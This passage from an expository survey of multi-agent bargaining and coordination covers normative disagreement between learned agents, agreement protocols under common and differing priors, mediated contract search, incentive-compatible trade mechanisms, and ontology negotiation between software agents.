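Someone who wants the highest total will choose Bach, which gives 5 instead of 4. Someone who cares most about the worse-off person will choose Stravinsky, which gives that person 2 instead of 1. Someone who follows Nash's rule will toss a coin, because the average gains of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, while either concert alone has a product of 4. These principles are all reasonable, but if the first person maximizes the total and the second favors the worse-off person, they go to different concerts and get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. It disappears if the payoffs are 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, because every impartial principle then allows a fair coin toss.

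The researchers trained agents with two learning methods. In the first, called LOLA, an agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what the other agent learns. In the second, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent learns a joint plan that maximises some measure of welfare, and punishes a partner that departs from the plan.

The simulations used four environments. Two of these, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, have one obvious way to cooperate. The others are the concert game, played repeatedly, and a modified coin game. In the modified game, the agents get the highest total by always collecting certain coins together, but one of them gains more from this. A pair that cares about equality will let the agent that gains less take some coins alone.

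When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, those in the first two environments usually cooperated. In the other two, pairs with the same measure of welfare did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different measures did much worse. LOLA agents have no explicit measure of welfare, but they had the same trouble because different runs of the concert game settled on different concerts.

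The modified coin game gives the clearest figures for tit-for-tat. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one measure of welfare. Two agents that maximised total reward scored 0.82, and two that also tried to limit inequality scored 0.95. A pair with one agent of each kind scored 0.12. Tit-for-tat agents in this game sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it. The published table appears to give 0.92 when the two agents swap places, so the score may depend heavily on which player holds which norm.

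Stastny and colleagues then built a *norm-adaptive* agent, which can switch between welfare measures on a list. If its partner seems to be following a different measure, the agent picks again from the list. It punishes only what it takes to be real cheating. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 when only the agent that disliked inequality could switch, and to 0.91 when only the other agent or both agents could.

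But a flexible agent can be exploited. If it accepts either measure and its partner accepts only one, they end up using the partner's. A principal who expects to meet flexible agents therefore does better by sending a rigid one, as with the stubborn assistants choosing a meeting time. But Stastny and colleagues prove that if two rigid agents each hold out for the norm they prefer, neither can get more than it would have got under the other's norm. In the concert game, the first person could get at most 2 and the second at most 1, and they actually get nothing.

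These agents chose from a short list of norms that the researchers wrote. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principles to use, but leave disagreements about beliefs or world models for future work. More recent evidence suggests that different kinds of agents bring different norms to bargaining. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), Bayesian programs often rejected offers in order to get more for themselves, people made concessions out of fairness, and language models accepted most offers. The total gains could still look similar, so a principal who checked only the results might not notice the difference.

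### Bargaining over the categories

Before two agents can average their payoffs, they need a common list of outcomes. Software can translate between some vocabularies, but if the agents must settle on one set of categories, they will care which one. *Bargaining over a common conceptual space* (LiCalzi and Maagli, 2013) treats this choice as a game.

A piece of fruit can be represented as a point on a disc, placed according to its firmness and colour. Two agents each divide the disc into "sound" and "spoiled" with a straight line, and they must agree on a single line. In LiCalzi and Maagli's game, one agent chooses where the shared line meets the top edge of the disc, and the other simultaneously chooses where it meets the bottom edge. Each must pick a point between those where the two original lines meet that edge. Each wants the shared line to misclassify as little of the disc as possible,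 judged by its own original line.

If the original lines don't cross, the agents disagree only about the strip between them, which one calls sound and the other calls spoiled. The game is zero-sum because each agent loses whatever part of the strip the other wins. Neither concedes anything at the end it controls, and the agent with more room to choose does better.

If the lines cross, both agents can lose. Suppose they cross at right angles in the centre of the disc. The agents agree that the left quarter is sound and the right quarter is spoiled, but they disagree about the top and bottom quarters. An agent that insists on all of one disputed quarter gives up more of the other, so each compromises a little. Under LiCalzi and Maagli's formula, each moves its end of the line 22.5 degrees out of a possible 90.

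The resulting line misses the centre and cuts off the tip of the left quarter, about 5 per cent of the disc. Both agents classed the fruit in this tip as sound, but under their shared standard it counts as spoiled. Judged by either agent's original line, the shared line misclassifies about 30 per cent of the disc. If each agent had moved its end halfway, which is the Nash bargaining solution here, the line would have misclassified 25 per cent and changed nothing they already agreed on. LiCalzi and Maagli prove that both agents always lose in this way when their lines are different diameters of the disc.

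This happens because each agent controls only one end of the line, much as two companies might each draft half of a joint standard. If they could propose whole lines, they would have no reason to agree to the worse one. The model also assumes they must reach a common standard, so neither can keep its own categories and just trade.

### How long it takes to agree on probabilities

A common model also needs common probabilities. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with a common prior can't "agree to disagree". If the probabilities they give to an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if neither person knows the other's evidence.

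The grower and the shipper can reach agreement just by repeating their estimates to each other. Suppose a storm will come on one of nine days, all equally likely at first, and will ruin the fruit only if it comes on day 3 or 4. The grower's forecast shows only whether the storm will come on days 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The shipper's shows only whether it will come on days 1–4, 5–8 or day 9. Each knows how the other's forecast divides the days. The storm will actually come on day 1.

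The grower's agent says that the chance of ruin is one in three. The shipper's agent, which knows only that the storm will come by day 4, says one in two. The grower's agent repeats one in three. The shipper's agent can now rule out day 4, because if the storm were coming then, the grower's agent could by now have worked that out and would have said that ruin was certain. The shipper's agent therefore also says one in three. They now agree, and each can work out the other's forecast from these answers.

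In a case with more evidence, one might expect the conversation to take far too long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), started from that conjecture and found it was wrong. For two agents with a common prior to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, about

$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

messages are enough, up to a constant factor. With both set at 0.1, that is on the order of a thousand messages. The number doesn't depend on how much the agents know, and each message can be as short as two bits. The best lower bound that Aaronson could prove for every possible method is much smaller, at about log(1/ε), but the method of repeating estimates sometimes needs almost 1/ε² bits.

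The computing is harder. Agents with limited computing power can imitate this conversation so well that nobody could tell them from perfect reasoners, but the time needed is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With δ and ε again set to 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a billion. Aaronson expected better methods to reduce this.

Real arguments are very different from these conversations. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90 per cent. If they are perfect reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average, but few people expect to be that persuasive. The length of the conversation doesn't explain this, so Aaronson returns to differences in priors and asks why anyone should trust their own prior over someone else's.

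Agents can also agree on an estimate that is less accurate than their combined information allows. Suppose two coins are tossed, and Alice sees one and Bob sees the other. Both will say there is an even chance that the coins match, so they agree at once, although together they have enough information to be certain. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate that people agree on is approximately correct.

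### Without a common prior

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, AAAI, 2026) does not assume that the agents share a common prior. It defines *⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement*, in which N agents have to agree about M quantities, each to within ε and with a small overall chance of failure δ. Each quantity depends on which of D possible states the world is in. The *prior distance* ν measures how far the agents' starting probabilities would have to move to become the same.

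Nayebi proves three lower bounds on the number of bits that the agents must exchange in the worst case, leaving out constant factors.

| Methods covered | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| All | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than a set fraction of ν | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Those that first build a common prior in a standard way, with each bit of a message having a limited effect on beliefs | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

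So ten times as many quantities require at least ten times as many bits, and doubling the number of agents quadruples the bits. For rich models, the important term is D in the last row. A model with 30 independent yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states, and each additional fact doubles that number. If ν stays the same, each additional fact also nearly doubles the resources needed to build a common prior.

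Nayebi's own method shows where D comes from. As long as the agents disagree, some message will eventually let one of them rule out states it had thought possible. Each agent can do this at most about D times. After at most about N²D messages for each quantity, their remaining beliefs fit a single prior, which they adopt before using Aaronson's method. By then, they may have learned almost everything there was to learn about which state they are in.

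With limited computing power, the time Nayebi's method takes grows exponentially with D. Rare events are a particular problem because agents who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling may need around a million samples to find a difference of about one part in a million between their priors. Even two agents who share a prior and only want to agree to within one half could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe if they must also appear to be perfect reasoners.

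Nayebi concludes that people and AI systems should try to agree on a small set of objectives and concentrate on situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. That seems right, but the bounds show that hard cases exist, not that every agreement between agents with rich models is hard to reach. D also doesn't appear in the bound that covers all methods. Agents with very different priors may still be able to agree easily on one number that matters to them.

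Agents could also try to agree only on what to do. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), they tell each other which action they expect to be best, instead of stating probabilities. But the paper proves that they may exchange any number of bits before they agree, even in games that need little communication, and that the value of what they agree on falls exponentially as the game needs more communication.

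*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compares agents that propose a single action with agents that send probabilities for each action. It tests whether those probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that things an agent gives a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. A stricter version requires this to hold even after accounting for what the other agent said just before. Agents with a long enough record of similar cases could check this without comparing priors. Both papers are about collaborators, so they don't solve Clifton's problem of parties that gain by misreporting.

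### When a common model is worth the price

The frost dispute shows what the parties could gain. If the grower's agent became convinced there would be no frost, it would value X at 6. Both sides would then prefer X, which they value at 6 and 7, to Z, which they value at 5 and 4.

Suppose frost affects only contract X, and the agents can wait for a forecast that will settle whether there will be frost. The grower's agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the forecast will rule out frost, in which case they will sign X. Otherwise they will sign Z. It expects 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2 from waiting, against 5 from signing Z now, so it would give up at most about 4 per cent of the contract's value to wait. The shipper's agent is sure that waiting will get it 7 instead of 4, so it should offer to pay for the forecast. The forecast should come from a source that the grower's agent trusts,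 because the shipper gains if the grower stops worrying about frost.

But they may not need to agree about frost. They could sign a contract that follows X if there is no frost and Z if there is. By their own beliefs, the grower's agent expects 5.2 from this contract and the shipper's agent expects 7, the same as with the forecast. Both do better than under Z unless frost is certain, so the contract isn't a bet. This works only if they can leave the terms open until they know whether there is frost. If the shipper has to commit its trucks in the spring, a forecast that both accept is worth much more.

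A common model is also more useful to parties that will work together for years and have to make decisions that no contract can list in advance. Even then, they need to agree only on questions that could change what they do. To find those questions, each agent can ask what it would sign if the other were right. If the grower's agent would turn down X even in a year without frost, the agents don't need to agree about the weather.

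## Procedures that find a deal from offers and answers alone

The grower's and shipper's agents found the contracts they could both accept by answering yes or no to four drafts. A contract with a hundred optional clauses has too many possible drafts to list, so someone has to decide which ones to ask about. Several procedures do this with a mediator that sees which drafts each party accepts or prefers, but not the internal model behind its answers.

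### One draft for everyone

Human mediators often work with a *single negotiating text* instead of having the parties exchange rival proposals. The mediator writes one draft, asks each side what is wrong with it, revises it and asks again. Neither side has to commit until the mediator offers a final version. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher’s Single Negotiating Text*, credits the method to Fisher, who described it with William Ury in *Getting to Yes*.

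US President Jimmy Carter used the one-text procedure at Camp David in 1978 to mediate between Egypt and Israel. In a Carnegie Endowment article, a member of the American team at the failed Israeli–Palestinian summit of 2000 recalls that Carter kept control of a text through more than twenty drafts, whereas the later summit "ran us". The comparison is weak evidence for the method, because the same article reports that the two sides in 2000 were very far apart on substance.

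### A hundred clauses

*Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) automates a version of the method Howard Raiffa described in 1982. A contract can include or omit each of 100 clauses, so there are about 10³⁰ possible contracts. Two simulated agents each have a table that assigns a random number between −1 and 1 to every pair of clauses. An agent values a contract by adding up the numbers for all the pairs in it. A mediator starts from a random contract and changes one clause at a time, keeping each change only if both agents vote for it.

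This search reaches 98 per cent of the highest possible total value when the clauses don't affect one another, but only about 87 per cent when they interact in pairs. To see why, suppose that refrigerated trucks alone would make the deal worth 2 less to the shipper and 1 more to the grower, while weekly collection alone would make it worth 2 less to the grower and 1 more to the shipper. Both clauses together would make it worth 3 more to each side. If both agents accept only improvements, one of them will reject whichever clause the mediator tries first.

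An agent can get past this obstacle by accepting some temporary losses. Klein and colleagues used a search method called *simulated annealing*, in which an agent accepts a change that lowers its value by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The "temperature" $T$ starts high and falls, so the agent accepts almost any change at first and only improvements by the end. The table gives each agent's final value as a share of the best it could have got from any contract, with agent 1 first.

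| | Agent 2 refuses losses | Agent 2 accepts some losses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 refuses losses | 0.73, 0.74 | 0.99, 0.51 |
| Agent 1 accepts some losses | 0.51, 0.99 | 0.84, 0.84 |

Two tolerant agents achieve 98 per cent of the best total. But the agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by refusing losses, whatever the other does, because a strict agent can pull a tolerant one towards the strict agent's favourite contract.

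A tolerant agent could become strict once it detects a strict opponent, but it would detect one too late. Telling the two types apart takes several hundred proposals, and the first hundred already settle about half of the final value. Starting at a lower temperature protects the tolerant agent, but the total is then hardly better than with two strict agents.

Klein and colleagues instead made the mediator tolerant, so that it sometimes continues from a draft that an agent has rejected. The agents can then safely vote for their own interests. Plain yes-or-no votes gave disappointing results, but the total rose to about 99 per cent of the best possible when agents also marked each vote as strong or weak and a strong yes could outweigh a weak no.

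This gave the agents a new way to cheat. An agent that marked every vote as strong got 0.93 against an honest one, which got 0.66. So the mediator began to count how often each agent got its way over the other's objection, and kept the two counts within three of each other. Against an honest opponent, an honest agent then got 0.84 and an exaggerator got 0.78. Against an exaggerator, an honest agent got 0.81 and another exaggerator got 0.79. Exaggerators did worse because they used up their wins on clauses that hardly mattered to them.

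Honesty was also the better choice against the other patterns of exaggeration tested, though some untested lie might still work. Tolerant search is also slow, taking about 800 proposals to settle, compared with 100 for strict agents. Every answer also reveals something about the agent that gives it. Because the votes compare one draft with another, each agent still has to check the final contract against its disagreement point.

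### Asking which way to move

When a draft has terms that can change by small amounts, such as prices and dates, a mediator can ask each party which way it would like to move them.

Suppose a draft is a point on a plane. One party's ideal is (0, 0), the other's is (10, 0), and each wants the draft as close to its own ideal as possible. The mediator starts at (5, 6), draws an arrow of length 1 from the draft towards each ideal, and moves the draft a little way along the sum of the arrows. The sideways parts cancel and the downward parts add up, so repeating this step moves the draft straight down to (5, 0). There the arrows point in opposite directions and cancel. The mediator has found a Pareto-optimal deal without learning how much either party values anything.

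But the arrows also cancel at every other point between the two ideals, so a draft that starts at (1, 0) stays there. A draft that starts at (2, 6) ends at about (3.2, 0) if the steps are small. Each step brings it closer to both ideals by the same amount, so it stays closer to the first party's ideal by the same margin as at the start. The procedure finds an efficient deal, but the starting draft determines how the parties divide the gains.

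Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, correct this by multiplying each arrow by the distance to that party's favourite point. If $x_k$ is the current draft, $x^{*}_i$ is party i's favourite, $g_i$ is its arrow of length 1 and $\alpha_k$ sets the size of the step, the next draft is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha_k \sum_i \lVert x_k - x^{*}_i \rVert \, g_i(x_k)$$

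At (3.2, 0), the second party now pulls with a strength of 6.8 and the first with 3.2. In this example, the draft ends at (5, 0) wherever it starts.

The parties don't have to calculate the arrows. The mediator shows a party a draft near the current one and asks whether it prefers the new one. The party answers "yes", "no" or "indifferent". With enough answers, the mediator can estimate the party's preferred direction as precisely as it likes. It can find the party's favourite point the same way.

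Gupta and colleagues prove that the drafts converge on Pareto-optimal deals if each party's losses rise smoothly from its favourite point, curving upwards everywhere, and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. They don't say how many steps this takes. Changing a party's payoffs doesn't affect the result as long as its preferences stay in the same order.

Nash's solution does not have this property, so no mediator that knows only the preferred directions can always find it. In the earlier tariff example, the candidate country's aversion to risk changes the Nash solution but not the direction the country prefers. The mediator would have to ask about lotteries to detect that aversion.

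In one test, ten simulated agents in two groups chose positions on a plane. Each wanted to be near the centre, close to its own group and away from the other group. Gupta and colleagues' method and Nash's rule produced similar formations. When the researchers squared the size of one group's payoffs, Nash's rule shifted in that group's favour, but the formation from their own method did not change.

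In another test, closer to the problem of different internal models, ten simulated investors shared one portfolio. Each predicted risks and returns from a different stretch of past prices, from five days to eight years, with some overlap between investors. The mediator saw none of these predictions. With 5 to 50 stocks, the more questions it asked, the closer its result came to the one it would have reached with exact directions. Even when it asked fewer questions per step than there were stocks, it usually ended closer to that result than it had started. But the most accurate version asked each investor 10,000 questions at every step for up to 1,000 steps, and although software could answer ten million questions, a person could not.

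The method also does not use the disagreement points. Suppose the first party would accept any draft within 8 of its ideal, but the second would accept only drafts within 4 of its own. Both would accept any draft between (6, 0) and (8, 0), but the method proposes (5, 0), which the second party rejects. The units can also affect the proposal, because distances and directions may change if the mediator measures a delay in hours instead of days.

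A party can gain by lying about what it wants, though not by overstating how strongly it feels. If the second party's real ideal is (10, 0) but it behaves as if its ideal were (20, 0), the draft ends at (10, 0).

### Why honesty has a price

Better questions can't fully remove the incentive to lie. Suppose a seller's cost c and a buyer's value v are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party knows only its own figure. If they traded whenever v was greater than c, the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases without a trade as zero.

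One way to get honest answers is to charge the buyer c and pay the seller v. Each party's report then affects whether they trade but not the price that party pays or receives, so neither can gain by lying. But the seller receives more than the buyer pays, and someone has to cover the difference, which averages 1/6, the entire average gain from trade. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no other procedure can do the same with a smaller subsidy.

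The general theorem covers a risk-neutral buyer and seller whose private values for an object are independent. Each person's value can fall anywhere in a range, and the two ranges overlap. If both act in their own interest and can refuse to take part, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider pays a subsidy.

This applies to procedures with any number of rounds. A mediator could ask the parties for their values in confidence and then play whatever strategies they would have used. If each party's strategy was already its best one, neither could gain by lying to the mediator. So it is enough to study procedures in which both parties report their values honestly.

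*Redesigning Disclosure Norms for AI-Mediated Commercial Negotiations* (Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion, 2026) proposes an AI intermediary that takes private information from both sides and suggests terms without necessarily revealing it. This could reassure a party that fears what the other side would do with its secrets. But the theorem already allows for a mediator that keeps every report secret, so confidentiality alone doesn't make it in a party's interest to be honest.

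There are exceptions when the assumptions fail. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2015) find that efficient trade is often possible when the parties' utility is not proportional to money.

### A posted price or a sealed bid

The simplest way to get honest answers is to post a price. A mediator names a price, such as 0.5, and asks each side whether it will trade. Neither side can change the price, so neither gains by lying or needs any belief about the other. This method misses some good trades. For example, if a buyer values the good at 0.8 and the seller values it at 0.6, the seller will refuse 0.5.

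In a sealed-bid auction, the buyer and seller each write down a price. If the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. The buyer has a reason to bid below its value v, and the seller to ask above its value c. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, then in the best-known equilibrium the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A buyer with value 0.6 bids about 0.48 and a seller with value 0.4 asks about 0.52, so they miss a gain of 0.2. Even so, Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no unsubsidised procedure has a higher average gain when values are uniform. But the traders need a common prior about the values, and each must expect the other to use its equilibrium strategy.

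*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) examines what happens if traders reason differently. In experiments with unfamiliar games, people often start with a naive assumption about the other side, such as that every bid is equally likely. Others expect their opponent to think this way and choose the best reply to that.

| Procedure | What each trader expects of the other | Share of the possible gain |
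|---|---|---|
| Posted price of 0.5 | Anything | 75% |
| Sealed bids | The equilibrium strategy | 84% |
| Sealed bids | Every bid is equally likely | 50% |
| Sealed bids | The other thinks every bid is equally likely | About 92% |

The rows for sealed bids assume that both traders reason in the same way. The 50 and 92 per cent figures both follow from Crawford's formulas. The 50 per cent corresponds to an average gain of 1/12. Crawford gives 1/24, which would be 25 per cent, but this is too low, because these traders make a deal one time in eight and gain at least 1/2 from each deal, so their average gain is at least 1/16. The 92 per cent is higher than the best equilibrium result because the traders in that case overestimate how hard the other side will bargain, and so shade their own prices less.

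Crawford also proves that if a mediator can't tell how the traders reason but wants honest reports from all of them, it has to use posted prices for almost any distribution of values. A single fixed price is then best. The auction can do better when traders predict each other's bids correctly, but parties with different internal models are especially likely to get these predictions wrong, so the posted price is the safer choice.

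Whoever sets the price still needs some idea of how much the traders value the fruit. At a price of 0.9, the traders would capture only 27 per cent of the possible gain. The buyer can ignore the seller's beliefs only if the seller knows nothing that would change how much the buyer values the fruit. If the seller may know that the fruit is about to rot, the seller's willingness to sell at 0.5 is a reason for the buyer to value it less.

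### Rules that don't depend on priors

With a posted price, some worthwhile trades never happen. In *Bargaining Under Incomplete Information with the Help of Delay*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023) look for a rule that needs no prior and under which every worthwhile trade eventually happens. They require that reporting honestly is each party's best choice whatever the other reports, that the parties agree to trade whenever there is a gain, and that neither loses by the trade. The date of the trade may depend only on the total gain, and at least one pair of reports must lead to immediate agreement.

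With values between 0 and 1, only one rule meets these conditions. The parties trade at the midpoint between v and c, but they wait until the deal has shrunk to a fraction v − c of its original worth. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.3, the price is 0.55 and the deal keeps half its worth, so each side gains 0.125. If the buyer instead claims a value of 0.6, the price falls to 0.45, but the longer wait leaves only 0.3 of the deal's worth, and the buyer gains 0.105, less than by telling the truth.

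The threat of this delay keeps the parties honest, whereas delay in Yildiz's models occurs because optimists expect a better share if they wait. The waste is at most 25 per cent of the largest possible gain for two parties, 38 per cent for three and 47 per cent for four. With uniform values, two parties capture half of the possible gain on average, compared with 75 per cent at a posted price of 0.5. Avoiding priors and treating all deals of the same size alike therefore sacrifices much of the gain, at least when a good fixed price is available. The rule also requires knowing the largest possible gain.

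Once the parties have reported, both would prefer to trade immediately, so they have a reason to abandon the rule. If they expected to abandon it, they would again have a reason to lie. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk show that the parties can keep to the rule without a binding commitment if they take turns making offers, because a party that departs from the expected pattern loses its whole share.

### Mediating the choice of agents

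The procedures so far take the negotiating agents as given. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) argues that mediators should also influence which AI agents the principals send, because the best agent for one principal depends on which agent the other sends.

For example, two principals might each choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose ordinary language, the first principal gains 5 and the second gains 3. If both choose the structured format, the first gains 3 and the second gains 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. A mediator can promise a bonus of 8 to any principal who chooses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Ordinary language is then the best choice for each principal, whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing.

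Madmon and Tennenholtz also use data from GLEE, a set of economic games between language models. Two principals, Alice and Bob, each pick one of 13 models to bargain for them, and the researchers estimate the payoffs from each pair's average results under many bargaining conditions. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium is for Alice to choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives them a combined payoff of about 0.073.

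If the platform allows only Google's Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash, the combined equilibrium payoff rises by about 11 per cent. Allowing Gemini 1.5 Flash too would add an equilibrium that is worse than having no restriction. A mediator who recommends pairs of models and gives vouchers to principals who follow the recommendation can raise the combined payoff by 29.6 per cent, or by about 20 per cent after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

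These gains are calculations from past games, and nobody has tried the mediator on real principals. The models that Alice and Bob choose are also several generations old. The mediator needs a table of how every pair of models performs, which is far more information than the answers that Klein's or Gupta's mediators use. A mediator in a single dispute could not collect such a table, though a platform that hosts thousands of negotiations could.

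A higher total can also leave one side worse off. In another of the paper's examples, one principal can give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. Without a mediator, each principal gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the other principal gets 4.62, but the one that would have used it gets 3.85 and would reject the ban if it could. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge this kind of objection and suggest that mediators could accept only changes that leave nobody worse off. They also concede that some markets correct themselves and that a badly designed intervention can do more harm than good.

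## Translating between agents that use different concepts

A mediator can ask a party which of two drafts it prefers only if the party understands both. The shipper's agent can't judge a draft that requires the fruit to arrive "before it turns", because nothing in its model matches the phrase. Someone has to translate, though the parties may not need much translated.

If the grower knows that the fruit won't spoil within two days at four degrees, the grower's agent can put those figures in the contract, and the shipper doesn't need a concept of ripeness. The grower has then done all the translating within its own model.

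This stops working when the shipper's choices affect the fruit in ways the contract doesn't mention. Some fruit gives off ethylene, a gas that ripens other fruit. A shipper with no concept of ripeness may load such fruit in the same truck, follow every term of the contract and still deliver a spoiled load. The grower can forbid this only if they think of it. The more a deal leaves to the other party's judgement, the more of the deal's concepts the parties have to translate.

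### Asking what a word means

Engineers came across this problem when they wanted programs to search each other's archives. *Ontology negotiation between intelligent information agents* (Bailin and Truszkowski, 2002) describes programs that resolve differences in their vocabularies by asking each other questions while they work. In its example, a scientist's agent sends a list of keywords to an agent that represents an archive. The conversation can go through five steps.

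1. The archive's agent looks for each keyword in its own ontology. If a keyword is missing, the agent looks up synonyms in WordNet, a digital dictionary, and searches for those.
2. If it finds a synonym, it asks the scientist's agent to confirm the meaning, since many words have several.
3. If it finds nothing, it can ignore the keyword or ask for a clarification. The scientist's agent can reply with synonyms from its own ontology, examples, a slightly broader term or a logical definition.
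4. When the search results arrive, the scientist's agent checks how their keywords relate to the query. If it can't see why a document is relevant, it asks for an explanation, and it can then question the facts in that explanation.
5. Either agent can add what it has learned to its own ontology.

Bailin and Truszkowski tried this on NASA's directory of data on global change and an index of wind and sea data from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. They report a working demonstration but no success rates, and they had chosen both archives in advance. The software used two of the six relevance tests they had designed.

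Learning can also make an ontology inconsistent. A definition from another agent may contradict something the learner already believes, and if the ontology includes arithmetic, no program can detect every such contradiction. Bailin and Truszkowski avoided the problem by letting an agent keep several meanings for one term.

### Sharing as few concepts as possible

An agent that learns every unfamiliar word other agents use will end up with an ontology that is large and slow to use. *Ontology negotiation in heterogeneous multi-agent systems* (van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues, 2007) presents ANEMONE, a system in which agents add a shared concept only when a conversation fails without it. Each agent keeps its own ontology unchanged and stores the shared concepts alongside it.

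The agents start by talking normally. The speaker usually picks the narrowest shared concept that covers what it means, and the hearer converts this into its own narrowest concept that covers the shared one. The hearer says so if it doesn't know the word or if the word may be too vague. The speaker then tries to define the concept using others they share. If that fails, the speaker shows the hearer examples, and the hearer works out how they fit into its own categories.

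The hearer can sometimes tell that a speaker who uses a general word doesn't have a more specific meaning in mind. Suppose the agents share the words "racquet games" and "tennis". If the speaker says "racquet games", the hearer can conclude that it doesn't mean tennis in particular, because it would have said "tennis".

In the trial, the agents represented news providers that sort their articles differently. For example, one agent looks for articles on "Basketball", which Yahoo's agent files under "NBA". Neither knows the other's word, but both can open the same web pages, so one can teach the other what its word means by pointing to articles. The agents eventually exchanged articles successfully. A fixed dictionary would have needed constant updates because some of Yahoo's topics, such as "Asian Tsunami Disaster", were temporary.

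van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues, in *Ontology Negotiation*, set two standards for a translation. It is *sound* if what the hearer understands follows from what the speaker meant. It is *lossless* if the hearer has no narrower concept that would also have been correct. Suppose a travel agent and a car rental firm share only the concept "road vehicle". The travel agent can describe a motorhome as a road vehicle without loss, because the firm has no narrower category that includes all motorhomes. But if the firm describes one of its "RV-XL" vehicles as a road vehicle, the travel agent understands only "vehicle", when it could have understood "motorhome". The agents then need another shared concept.

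The simplest of the three protocols adds a shared concept whenever the speaker has no exact equivalent for what it wants to say. This protocol is always sound and lossless, but the agents teach each other concepts they don't need, which the third protocol avoids. These guarantees assume that agents never make mistakes when they sort examples into their own categories.

Soundness is the right standard for translating statements of fact, but not orders. If the travel agent orders a motorhome and the firm translates this as "road vehicle", the firm may think a small car will do. To fill the order safely, the firm needs a term narrower than "motorhome", such as "RV-XL". A contract therefore has to be translated differently for each party. The party that must perform a duty can safely translate it into a narrower term, while the party that benefits can safely translate it into a broader one.

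### Learning a vocabulary from the rules of a task

Both of these systems give the agents some way to discuss meanings. Chocron and Schorlemmer (2020) study agents that cannot discuss meanings in *Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions*, which extends a paper they published in 2017. The agents have different vocabularies and share only the rules of a task, such as who can say what and when. An agent learns what a foreign word means by ruling out meanings that would break the rules.

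For each foreign word $w$, the agent keeps a confidence $\omega(v,w)$ that it means the same as the agent's own word $v$. At first, all of its own words are equally likely. Whenever it hears $w$, it checks which meanings the rules allow at that point. For each meaning that they forbid, it makes the update

$$\omega(v,w) \leftarrow (1-r)\,\omega(v,w)$$

where $r$ is a penalty between 0 and 1. It then rescales the confidences so that they add up to 1. For the rest of the conversation, it takes $w$ to mean whichever allowed word has the highest confidence.

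In a simplified version of their example, an Italian waiter serves an English customer. The waiter knows five words a customer might say: *birra*, *vino* and *acqua* (beer, wine and water), and *media* and *piccola* (a pint and a half pint). Customers can name a drink only right after the waiter asks what they want, and a size only right after the waiter asks what size.

The waiter asks for the order and hears "beer". He starts with a confidence of 0.2 in each of the five possible meanings. The rules forbid the two sizes at this point, so with r = 0.3 his confidence in each size falls to 0.14. After rescaling, his confidence is about 0.23 for each drink and 0.16 for each size. He picks one of the drinks at random, say *birra*, and asks for the size, and the customer says "pint". The rules now forbid the three drinks, so the two sizes become the most likely meanings of "pint", at about 0.24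 each. After hearing "beer" in ten such conversations, the waiter's confidence that it means either particular size is below 1 per cent.

The waiter can't work out from these rules whether "beer" means *birra* or *vino*, because customers can say either at the same points in the conversation. Chocron and Schorlemmer therefore let the agents carry out several different tasks. If another task allows wine at a point where it forbids beer, the waiter can learn the difference from that task.

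A meaning may seem forbidden only because of an earlier mistake, so the penalty makes it less likely without ruling it out. Suppose the waiter takes "water" to mean wine, and the customer then orders a "beer". If the rules forbid ordering both wine and beer, the waiter will wrongly count this against *birra* as the meaning of "beer". A more careful agent, the "reasoner", checks which rule the new word would break. If that rule also involves an earlier word, the reasoner applies a smaller penalty when it is less sure what the earlier word meant.

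In tests on randomly generated rules, agents with 12-word vocabularies usually learned every word correctly in fewer than 200 conversations. The table shows the average number of conversations that pairs of agents needed to learn eight words. It also includes a purely logical agent, which lists every possible translation and crosses out those it can prove wrong.

| Rules in each task | Simple agent | Reasoner | Logical agent |
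|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 216 | 164 | 311 |
| 8 | 149 | 112 | 204 |
| 10 | 126 | 96 | 158 |

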